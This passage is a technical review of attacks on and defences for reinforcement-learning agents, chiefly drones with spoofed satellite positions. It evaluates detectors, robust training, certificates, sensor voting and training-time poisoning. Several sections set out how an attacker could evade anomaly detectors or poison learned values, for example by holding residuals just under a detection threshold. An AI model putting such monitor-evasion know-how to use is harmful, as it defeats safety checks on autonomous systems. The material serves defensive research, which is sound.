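Low regret alone is a poor goal. A drone that never leaves its launch pad has zero regret, because no false observation can make it do worse. Belaire and colleagues therefore offer a way to weigh regret $\delta$ against ordinary value:

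$$U=V-\beta\delta .$$

Suppose flying is worth 61 without an attack and −10 under the worst one, while staying on the pad is always worth 0. The regret of flying is the difference between its two values, 71. With $\beta=0.5$, flying scores 25.5 and the drone takes off. With $\beta=1$, flying scores −10 and the drone stays on the pad, as it would if the designer considered only the worst case.

Calculating the exact regret would mean considering every possible attacker, so they approximate it by adding up a smaller quantity at each step:

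$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(z')\big],$$

where $z$ is the observed state and $N(z)$ contains every true state that could lie behind it. The first two terms compare the immediate reward of the chosen action in the observed state with its lowest reward in any of those states. Standard algorithms can minimise this sum without practising against an attacker. However, the next state $z'$ follows from the observed state rather than the true one, so the calculation traces the path the drone thinks it is on. That is reasonable for small errors but not for a large spoofed offset.

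Because these policies aren't trained against a particular attacker, they may also be more robust to unfamiliar ones. Another method, trained against a learned attacker, scored 6,289 on HalfCheetah without an attack, but 3,414 when the team added random noise to its observations. RAD-PPO scored 4,426 without an attack and 4,387 with the noise. The team also tested its policies against attacks planned over several steps and computed directly against the victim, which is a much harder test than random noise.

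### Acting on a doubtful belief

An agent with memory can try to estimate the true state while allowing for a false report. In the earlier row of four cells with the goal in the third, the agent predicted its position with probabilities $(0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300)$. It then received a false "not the goal" and, because it trusted the report, gave the goal a probability of zero. Suppose the agent instead assumes that an attacker hides the goal half the time. The report then has a probability of 0.5 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and Bayes' rule gives

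$$(0.080,\;0.360,\;0.200,\;0.360).$$

The agent now gives a one in five chance to being at the goal. If nobody is attacking, this estimate is too high and may make the agent search longer than it needs to. If the attacker always hides the goal, the estimate is too low, because the correct chance is one in three.

Belaire and colleagues use such beliefs to define adversarial counterfactual error, the value of the observed state without an attack minus the value of the agent's belief under attack. They approximate this error by a sum over future steps. During training, they reward each action for its return and penalise it in proportion to its estimated error.

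They also prove a limit on how far the approximation can be from the true error. If $\Xi$ is the largest difference between the transitions the agent would expect from the observed state and those it experiences under attack, and $K$ is the highest possible value, the approximation is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100, and the limit is then $9{,}900\,\Xi$. No return can exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out once $\Xi$ passes about 0.01. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments. Belaire and colleagues tested it on robots, Atari games and the motorway task, using one-step attacks and PA-AD, an attack trained against the victim. They report better results than earlier defences.

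Protected, one of those earlier defences, prepares several policies in advance and chooses among them by running them against the attacker. Belaire and colleagues object that it needs 800 complete runs to adapt. The objection is fair for a drone or a car, which may crash on the first run.

### False alarms and delay

A detector tries to find false observations instead of tolerating them. It usually predicts the next observation, measures how much the reported one differs from the prediction, and adds up the differences over time. When the total is too large, the detector raises an alarm and the agent uses the predicted observation instead of the reported one.

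Suppose the drone predicts each fix from the last fix and its own speed, and that the difference $e_t$ in the east–west direction normally varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 metres. An attacker makes the reported position drift east at 2 metres a second, which adds 2 metres to every difference. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single difference is too large. The alternative keeps a running total,

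$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-1),$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold. Subtracting 1 metre each time stops ordinary variation from building up. A second total does the same for drift to the west. With one fix a second, the rules perform as follows on average:

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the drift |
|---|---:|---:|
| One difference above 6 m | 6 minutes | 44 seconds |
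| One difference above 8 m | 4.4 hours | 12 minutes |
| Running total above 10 m | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Running total above 16 m | 2.7 hours | 16 seconds |

Raising a threshold always reduces false alarms and delays detection, but with the running total, the same added delay prevents many more false alarms. The running total still detects slow attacks late. With the 10-metre threshold, a drift of 4 metres a second moves the reported position about 16 metres before the alarm, a drift of 1 metre a second moves it 38 metres, and a drift of half a metre a second moves it about 70 metres.

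An attacker who knows the rule and the prediction can avoid the alarm altogether. Because the counterfeit signal replaces the real one, the attacker can remove the random variation and make every difference exactly 1 metre. The running total then stays at zero while the reported position moves 60 metres every minute. The designer could add a check for differences that vary too little, but the attacker could respond by adding realistic noise, an approach that illusory attacks take to its limit.

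An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because once the drone stops using its satellite fixes, it is in the same situation as a drone whose fixes an attacker has blocked. An attacker who can trigger the alarm can also trigger whatever fallback rule follows it.

### Monitoring the agent's reactions

Some detectors monitor how an observation affects the agent's internal activity. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues recorded the activity of every unit in a driving policy's network and looked for unusual patterns. They fitted 11 standard anomaly detectors to 500 samples of normal driving, then tested them on attacks that made the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. At the largest attack size, eight of the 11 separated normal from attacked samples almost perfectly.

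That attack made large changes to the observation. If the car tracks five vehicles, its observation is 20 numbers between 0 and 1, so no change can have a size above 4.5. The largest attack had a size of 3.0.

Pintor and colleagues also show that stopping the car at the first alarm prevents most crashes. But they set the detector to raise a false alarm on 10% of normal steps, and an episode lasts up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, the car would complete only about 1.5% of normal 40-step drives without stopping. Alarms on neighbouring steps are probably related, so the true share may be higher, but the crash rate does not measure these unnecessary stops. The attacker targeted only the driving policy and did not try to keep the network's activity looking normal. Pintor and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors for image classifiers.

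Havens and colleagues monitor rewards instead. A supervising policy compares the rewards received with those the agent expected, and switches to a separate policy when the two no longer match. A believable series of false observations can fool a detector that only checks predictions, but here the attacker would also have to make the poor rewards look expected. The method works only if the attacker can't alter the rewards, and it can only react after something has gone wrong, which for the drone beside the mast may mean after it has crashed.

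### Detecting a drifting satellite position

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, monitor the agent to detect spoofed satellite navigation signals in a drone flown by a learned policy. Their detector tracks the output of the policy's critic, the network that estimates the return from the current observation and action. This estimate approaches zero as the drone nears its goal on a normal flight, but stays low under spoofing.

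The detector looks for the moment at which the estimates change their pattern. It considers every possible run length $l$, the number of steps since the last change, and keeps an average of the critic's estimates for each. When a new estimate $q_t$ arrives, the detector updates the probability of each run length according to how well its average $\mu_l$ predicted the estimate:

$$P(l_t=l+1)\;\propto\;P(l_{t-1}=l)\,(1-H)\,p(q_t\mid\mu_l),$$

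where $H$ is the assumed chance of a change at any step. If the most probable run length falls to a set limit or below, the detector reports spoofing. Under their update rule, the probability that a new run has just begun is always $H$, whatever the latest estimate. The alarm therefore has to wait for later estimates that fit a new run better than the old one.

In the test attack, the reported position starts to move after 100 seconds. Over 50 steps it shifts from the drone's true position to a fixed point:

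$$\tilde P_t=(1-w_t)P_t+w_tP^{\text{target}},$$

with $w_t$ rising steadily from 0 to 1. The simulation also assumes that the false signals match real ones in strength, phase and delay.

Panda and Guo report near-perfect accuracy for their detector over 20 test episodes, but only in a chart. It did better than a neural network that learns normal sequences, a standard statistical test for drift, and a check on the signals themselves. The attack was designed to pass the signal check, so beating that check is weak evidence that the detector is good. The comparison covers accuracy, missed attacks and false alarms, but not how far the drone strays before an alarm.

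The attack is also easier to detect than a gradual one. Once it is complete, the drone receives the same position however it moves, so comparing that position with the drone's own speed should reveal the attack. False positions that still followed the drone's movement but drifted by 1 metre a second would be harder to detect, and Jung and colleagues found that such a drift could pass a real autopilot's check.

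The attacker also did not try to evade the detector. The critic's estimates come from the false observations, so an attacker who knows the critic could choose positions that keep the estimates in their normal pattern. A perfect illusory attack would do this automatically. Havens and colleagues' detector uses the rewards the agent receives, so it might catch such an attack.

### Continuing to fly on false positions

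The same group also trained a drone policy to finish its mission despite spoofing. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) start with a policy trained to withstand interference with its actions. They then expose it to false observations in stages, allowing larger changes to the observations at each stage.

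At each stage, the trainer looks at the temporal-difference error, the bracketed correction in the Q-learning formula. Large or unusual errors show that the critic's estimates no longer fit what happens. The trainer adjusts the critic so that its errors under the stronger attack have nearly the same distribution as the previous critic's errors. The stages end when one differs little from the next. This is meant to let the agent get used to worse observations while keeping what it has already learned.

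The new policy was trained only on small gradient-based changes but tested against satellite spoofing. Under fixed spoofing, it completed about 99–100% of missions, compared with 20–24% for the best other robust policy. A policy with no robust training did much worse than the new policy but better than the other robust one, so training for the wrong attack seems to have been worse here than no robust training. Under a second attack, designed to lure the drone towards obstacles, the new policy earned the highest rewards and reduced the median number of steps to finish by up to 22% compared with the best other robust policy.

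These are the strongest results here for a learned drone policy under spoofing, and success against an unfamiliar attack is stronger evidence than success against a familiar one. But the policy might still fail against an attack designed around it, because an attacker who practised against the trained drone could look for offsets that its training had missed.

Panda and colleagues also prove that performance falls by a limited amount if the temporal-difference errors under a new attack stay close to those of the final training stage. An operator can't check that condition until the attack happens, so the result helps explain when the training should carry over to new attacks but doesn't guarantee protection against every attacker with a given budget.

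### Repairing the observation

A defence can also clean every observation, whether or not anything looks wrong. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, clean three copies of a driving policy's input and average the results. They add a little random noise to the first copy, reconstruct the second with a network trained to reproduce normal observations, and keep only the main patterns found in normal data for the third. The policy needs no retraining.

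| Motorway test | Average reward | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack, no defence | 30.63 | 0.03 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| Attack, random noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 |
| Attack, reconstruction only | 6.94 | 0.24 |
| Attack, main patterns only | 7.15 | 0.26 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 |

In a simpler test, where the car merges with other traffic, the average raised the reward under attack from 2.90 to 11.49, close to the 11.93 that the undefended car earned without an attack. Surprisingly, the average does much better than each of its parts. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the methods make up for each other's weaknesses, but they don't test this explanation. They also give no score for the defended car without an attack, so we don't know how much the defence lowers the reward in ordinary driving.

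The main weakness is that Mohan and colleagues calculate the false observation in their attack from the policy alone, as if the cleaning steps weren't there. An attacker who knew about these steps could calculate a change that still had the desired effect after the averaging. The results should therefore count only as evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

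### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including one designed around the defence, so there is no need to choose which attack to test. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main kinds. CARRL calculates the lowest value each action could have if the true state were anywhere near the observed one, and picks the action for which this value is highest. CROP, a framework from 2022, can certify how far an observation may move before the policy changes its action. Other methods certify the return of a whole episode.

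The episode certificates usually apply to a smoothed policy, which adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. The noise hides part of the attacker's change. The budget $\epsilon$ limits all the changes in an episode together:

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$. If a smoothed drone completes its delivery with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least

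$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues developed this kind of bound for reinforcement learning in 2021. For a drone that normally succeeds 99% of the time, it gives:

| Attack budget $\epsilon$ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---:|
| $\sigma$ | 91% |
| $2\sigma$ | 63% |
| $3\sigma$ | 25% |
| $4\sigma$ | 5% |

Suppose the drone can fly with noise of $\sigma = 5$ metres in every position fix. Shifting a single fix by 20 metres uses a budget of $4\sigma$, so the certificate guarantees only a 5% chance of success. Keeping that offset for 50 fixes uses $20\sqrt{50}$, or 141 metres, which is 28 times $\sigma$. The guarantee is then practically zero, although the drone might still succeed. A budget of 5 metres spread evenly over 50 fixes allows an offset of only 0.7 metres in each.

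More noise would raise the certified budget, but a drone with 50 metres of noise in its position would hit the mast even with no attack. Certificates for single actions have the same problem. If two positions 20 metres apart require different actions, a policy that acts correctly at both can't keep its action unchanged for 10 metres around each, because the two regions would meet. Smoothing therefore can't protect a drone against a large false offset if the drone observes only its position.

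The September 2026 work by Li, Panda and Xiang extends episode certificates to operators who want to avoid rare disasters. Instead of the average return $G$, they certify

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad\beta<0,$$

which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Take a drone that earns 61 on 99% of flights and −97 on the rest, for an average of 59.4. With $\beta=-0.01$ its score is 57.2, and with $\beta=-0.05$ it is −5.6. A slower drone that always earned 50 would score 50 in both cases, so the more cautious operator would choose it.

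To calculate the bound, they replace the set of allowed attacks with a larger set that is easier to search. The result is still a valid lower bound, though it may be lower than necessary. In standard simulated tasks and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained to avoid risk usually had higher certified bounds than policies trained for the average return, especially with large attack budgets. Too much caution lowered the bound again, because the policies gave up too much return. The certificates cover only a limited total change, so they don't extend to a position that is wrong by hundreds of metres.

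### How many sensors are enough

A system with redundant sensors can tolerate errors of any size, as long as the attacker doesn't control too many of the sensors. Control theorists study this problem as secure state estimation. In the simplest case, the sensors are identical and noiseless, and the attacker controls $s$ of them.

If the attacker can block up to $s$ sensors but can't falsify them, $s+1$ sensors are enough, because at least one will still give a correct reading. If the attacker can falsify $s$ sensors, the agent needs $2s+1$, so that the intact ones are always in the majority. Suppose a drone has two sensors, one reporting 100 metres and the other 600, and one of them has been falsified. The drone can't tell which reading is correct without a third, intact sensor to match it. With only $s+1$ sensors, the agent can still detect falsification, since at least one intact sensor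 will disagree with the false readings, but it can't always recover the correct value. If the attacker blocks $b$ sensors and falsifies $f$ others, the agent needs $b+2f+1$.

Real sensors are noisy, so even uncorrupted ones don't agree exactly. If one of three sensors is corrupted, the drone can take the middle reading. For example, if the uncorrupted sensors report 100 and 103 metres and the corrupted one reports 600, the middle reading is 103, while the average is about 268. However large the false reading is, the middle reading stays within the range of the two uncorrupted ones. When sensors measure different things, the condition for recovering the state with $s$ corrupted sensors is that the drone could still work it out after losing any $2s$ sensors.

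The count only helps if the attacker has to defeat the sensors separately. Three satellite receivers on the same drone can all accept the same counterfeit signal, in which case $s$ is three and the majority is false. A satellite receiver, a camera that recognises landmarks and a radio rangefinder would be harder to deceive together, although they differ in accuracy and may fail in different weather. An attacker who knows the voting rule would look for a weakness that two of them share.

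The agent must also compare the sensors explicitly. On the drone that Jung and colleagues attacked, a separate check could have given the accurate depth image priority over the satellite receiver's position whenever the image showed something close ahead.

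## Attacks on observations during training

Most of the attacks so far target a finished policy. Attacks during training instead corrupt what the agent learns.

### One corrupted update

If the attacker reports $\tilde s_{t+1}$ in place of the true next state, the Q-learning rule from earlier becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

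For example, a drone flies to its landing pad through cells A, B and C. Landing earns 100 and every other step earns 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, flying straight on is worth 81 from A, 90 from B and 100 from C. From B the drone can also take a longer route, worth 60. A walled yard, D, is next to B. The drone has never earned anything there, so D's value entries are all 0.

The drone now flies from B to C, but the attacker reports D. With $\alpha=0.5$, the entry for flying on from B becomes

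$$90+0.5\,[\,0+0.9\times0-90\,]=45 .$$

The way round now looks better. The drone has also recorded its position as D when it is at C, so if it flies on and lands, it wrongly credits the 100 to the yard, whose entry rises to $0+0.5\,(100-0)=50$. On the next flight every observation is accurate, but the error still spreads. When the drone moves from A to B, the highest entry at B is 60, so the entry for A drops to $81+0.5\,[0.9\times60-81]=67.5$.

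| Entry | Before | After the false report | After the next flight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fly on from A | 81 | 81 | 67.5 |
| Fly on from B | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Go round from B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fly on from D | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Further flights would pull A's entry towards 54, and the entries for the cells before A would follow. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry would never fly on from B again, so it would never discover the mistake. An agent that sometimes tries other actions would recover quickly, since a single accurate attempt raises B's entry to 67.5.

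Neural networks spread such errors faster, because a correction for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Many deep reinforcement learning agents also store their transitions and train on each one repeatedly. Some replay the transitions with the largest prediction errors most often, so they would replay a false one that is off by 90 especially often.

An attacker who always reports C as D does less harm during training. As long as the drone stays out of the real yard, D's entry climbs to 100 and B's returns to 90, because D has become the label for C. But when the attack stops, the drone mistakes the real yard for the last cell before the pad.

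For falsified rewards, Huang and Zhu proved that small changes have limited effects. If the attacker always gives the same false reward $\tilde r$ for the same transition, the learned values satisfy

$$\lVert\tilde Q^*-Q^*\rVert\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\lVert\tilde r-r\rVert .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, falsifying every reward by up to 1 can change a learned value by at most 10. This limit does not apply when the attacker falsifies observations. In the update for B, reporting D in place of C has the same effect as falsifying the reward by 90, even though cells C and D may be only metres apart.

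### Poisoning a network-defence agent

An early experiment showed how much damage a few false readings can do. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, trained agents to protect a critical server in an emulated network of 100 machines. The agent sees which machines are compromised and which links are up, and it can isolate a machine, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. Without false readings, the best policy in the harder of two set-ups saved the server and kept 82 machines out of the intruder's reach.

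The attacker falsifies the next state in the agent's training records by marking clean machines as compromised and compromised machines as clean. It has no access to the agent's neural network. In the harder set-up, it knows 51 of the machines and trains its own agent on that part of the computer network. It then looks for the false readings that lead its own agent to give the best next action the lowest value.

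In the most powerful version, the attacker could raise false alarms on eight particular machines and hide intrusions on two, falsifying at most two readings of each kind per step. The intruder then captured the server in almost every run. The attack worked on two different learning algorithms, although the attacker had practised on only one. But when the attacker could raise false alarms on only six machines, one false reading of each kind per step did more harm than two, probably because the attack then affected more training steps.

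Han and colleagues propose a defence that reverses the attack. For each reported state, the defender looks for changes to the readings that would make its preferred action look better, and trains on the altered record. This reduced the average share of runs in which the server was compromised to under 30%. The defence helped even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings, and it usually did no harm without an attack.

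A weakness of the method is that the defender chooses its preferred action from the reported state, which may be false, and evaluates that action using Q-values that may already be poisoned. It could also remove a true reading that should change its choice. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence, so the 30% may be optimistic. Checking every machine also slowed training considerably.

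### A limit on what any learner can recover

A learner who knows that the attacker always swaps C and D can swap them back. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (October 2025) describes an attacker who prevents this by choosing the swap at random. Before training starts, the attacker draws a false version of the environment, then shows it to the learner throughout training. The learner may know the probability of each false version but not which one was drawn.

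Let $X$ be the true transition probabilities, which could be any of $M$ possibilities, and let $Y$ be the ones the learner sees. The attacker chooses $P(Y\mid X)$ so that $Y$ carries as little information about $X$ as possible, within a budget for the average cost of the changes. This is a standard problem in rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory. The learner's expected regret $R$ then satisfies

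$$R\ge\varepsilon P_e,\qquad H(P_e)+P_e\log_2 M\ge H(X\mid Y).$$

Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for the true environment, measured from the starting state where that loss is largest. $P_e$ is the chance that the best possible guess at $X$ is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the loss from using the wrong policy. $H(X\mid Y)$ is the learner's remaining uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second formula is Fano's inequality, which implies that a learner with a lot of remaining uncertainty must often guess wrong.

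The proof treats the learner's policy as a guess at the environment. Each environment has its own best policy, so a wrong guess leads to a loss of at least $\varepsilon$. With two equally likely environments and a $Y$ that reveals nothing, any guess is wrong half the time. If $\varepsilon = 10$, the learner therefore loses at least 5 on average. Fano's inequality alone gives a weaker bound here, an error probability $P_e$ of at least 0.23.

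In a test with three states and two possible environments, the learner lost about 44% of the value it could have obtained without the attack. Its best response was a policy that was not optimal for either environment.

"Invincible" means that no way of processing the corrupted data can beat the bound, even for a learner who knows how the attacker chooses. It doesn't mean that the attack is undetectable, that the learner earns nothing or that the attacker can pick the learner's policy. The theorem also has demanding conditions:

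- Every possible environment must need a different policy. If one policy is best in all of them, confusing them costs nothing.
- The learner must be unsure about the environment to begin with. A drone with a reliable map has much less to lose.
- $Y$ must be the learner's only evidence, and learning must stop before accurate observations arrive.

The last condition is easy to violate. With three states, an attacker using the random relabelling described earlier has only six relabellings to draw from, and two trusted readings of different states would reveal which one was drawn. The true state may also be recoverable in the paper's own three-state test, because the attacker relabels the states but leaves the rewards unchanged. Every combination of state and action has a different reward, so a learner who knew the reward table could identify the true state from the reward it received.

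The result is therefore a strong argument for giving a learner some evidence the attacker can't tamper with, though it does not show that training under attack is hopeless.

### Altering the environment instead

The 2025 paper illustrates its theorem with a military example in which nobody falsifies an observation. One side sends drones to learn whether its opponent has strong air defences. If the opponent has them, it switches them on for the whole training period with probability one half. If it doesn't, it borrows some with the same probability. The drones are equally likely to meet strong defences in either case, so their accurate reports reveal nothing about the opponent's real defences.

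Huang and colleagues call this environment poisoning and distinguish it from an attack on sensing. They describe a 2020 version by Rakhsha and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the whole decision process and wants the agent to learn a chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$. It looks for the smallest change to the transition probabilities that makes this policy best by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\lVert\tilde P-P\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi^\dagger,\tilde P)\ge\rho(\pi,\tilde P)+\epsilon,$$

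where $\rho$ is the long-run average reward. The condition has to hold only for policies $\pi$ that differ from $\pi^\dagger$ in a single state. With 100 states and 4 actions that leaves 300 comparisons, whereas there are $4^{100}$ policies in all. Changing a small number of probabilities was enough to teach the chosen policy.

Changing the environment and falsifying observations can look the same to the learner. An attacker who wants the drone to avoid the direct route could put a powerful fan beside it or falsify the positions that the drone reports there. Either way, the training data would show that flying straight on leads somewhere bad. Extra sensors and authenticated messages can expose the false positions but not the fan, because the fan really does blow the drone off course. To detect that attack, the designer would have to inspect the training site or simulator.

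### Can withholding signals teach a policy?

The 2021 survey left this question open, and the closest experiment on it is the reward-timing attack mentioned earlier. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who controls the scheduler, the program that decides when each computing task runs. The attacker can read the learner's memory but can't write to it. It can delay each reward by up to eight steps, release it in place of a later one, or drop it.

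When the attacker only wanted a low score, almost any delay of the rewards worked. Agents learning Pong and Breakout ended up with nearly the lowest possible scores, even when the attacker released stored rewards at random. Agents that already played well lost their skill if they kept training under the attack.

Teaching a particular behaviour took more planning. The attacker's goal was to make the agent stay still in states where it should move. One simple rule was to release the largest stored reward when the agent preferred to stay still in such a state, and the smallest when it didn't. This rule worked much better than random delays, as did an attacker that learned its own schedule.

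Sarkar and colleagues then tested a basic defence that uses time stamps to reject any reward arriving out of order. The attacker could still drop rewards or shift the whole sequence later, and scores in Pong stayed close to the minimum. Targeted attacks still beat random ones. Suppose five actions earn 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. If the attacker drops the first reward and passes on the rest in order, the defence accepts them, but the learner credits each one to the previous action, so the 1 goes to the second action instead of the third. To avoid this error, the learner would need to use the time stamps to match each reward to its own step.

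These results don't settle the question for observations, because this attacker didn't alter them. The attacker also did more than withhold information. A delayed reward replaces another reward, so the learner receives a false number, whereas a jammed observation can leave a visible gap.

For a simple learner, though, a short argument shows that jamming alone can be enough to make the agent prefer a policy the attacker chooses. Suppose all rewards are zero or positive, every entry in the Q-table starts at 0, and the agent skips an update when an observation is missing. The attacker blocks the next observation whenever the agent takes an action that differs from the chosen policy, so the entries for those actions stay at 0. The entries for the policy's own actions rise to that policy's true return, provided the agent keeps reaching every state with its observation intact. The agent then prefers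 the attacker's policy in every state where its return is above zero.

In the drone example, the attacker would block the observation after every straight flight from B. The entry for flying straight would stay at 0 while the entry for the way round rose to 60. The attacker would have to block many observations at first, but once the drone preferred the way round, only the observations after its occasional experiments with flying straight would need blocking. If the drone experiments on 5% of its steps, the attacker would then block at most 5% of its observations.

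To use this attack, the attacker must know the agent's state and action at each step. The attacker can't use it to teach the drone to crash, because the entry for an untried action is 0, which is higher than the −100 for a crash. The argument fails for a neural network, where training on other actions can change the estimate for a blocked one. So the answer to the 2021 question is yes for at least one learner, but experiments are needed to show how far this extends to deep reinforcement learning.

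### Protecting the training data

Huang and Zhu suggest that learners should detect and discard corrupted feedback, and that designers should use cryptography and backup channels, but they don't test these ideas. The next table shows what the experiments on learning agents have covered.

| Defence | Tested by | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing suspected false readings | Han and colleagues | Attacker who does not adapt to the defence |
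| Learning only from complete transitions | Chasalow and colleagues | Missing readings without an attacker |
| Marking a gap as a separate state | Chasalow and colleagues | Missing readings without an attacker |
| Rejecting rewards that arrive out of order | Sarkar and colleagues | Attacker who works around the check |

Discarding incomplete transitions avoids learning from invented data, but the jammer in the argument above exploits this rule. One of the agents that Chasalow and colleagues tested learned only from complete transitions and acted at random whenever a reading was missing. It did badly, though the random actions may have hurt it more than the discarded data did.

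Marking gaps gives better protection in the drone example. The drone treats "no observation" as a place. Flying on from that place leads to a landing, so the entry for doing so rises to 100, and the entry for flying on from B recovers to 90. The attacker could respond by also blocking observations in places where flying on causes a crash. If half the gaps led to a landing and half to a crash, flying on from a gap would be worth about 0. In Chasalow and colleagues' tests with random losses, this method performed worse as more readings went missing, then improved again at the highest rates. They suggest it improved because the agent then had only a few common situations to learn about.

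Discarding records that look false is harder than discarding incomplete ones. A limit on the size of each correction would reject the false report that lowered B's entry, but it would also reject the drone's first real crash, which is just as surprising.

Authentication avoids that judgement. The sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each message so the receiver can tell whether anyone has changed it. Numbering the messages also lets the receiver tell when one is missing. Authentication would stop an attacker on the radio link from swapping C for D. It wouldn't help if a counterfeit satellite signal had fooled the sensor, which would then authenticate a false position.

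One advantage of training over flight is that the agent doesn't have to learn from an observation immediately, so the designer can check the whole record after the drone lands. In the example, the drone appears to go from B to the walled yard and then straight to the pad, which is impossible. A check like this would catch isolated falsehoods but could miss a consistent relabelling. An attacker who knew about the check could also put an obvious falsehood into every flight it didn't want the drone to learn from.
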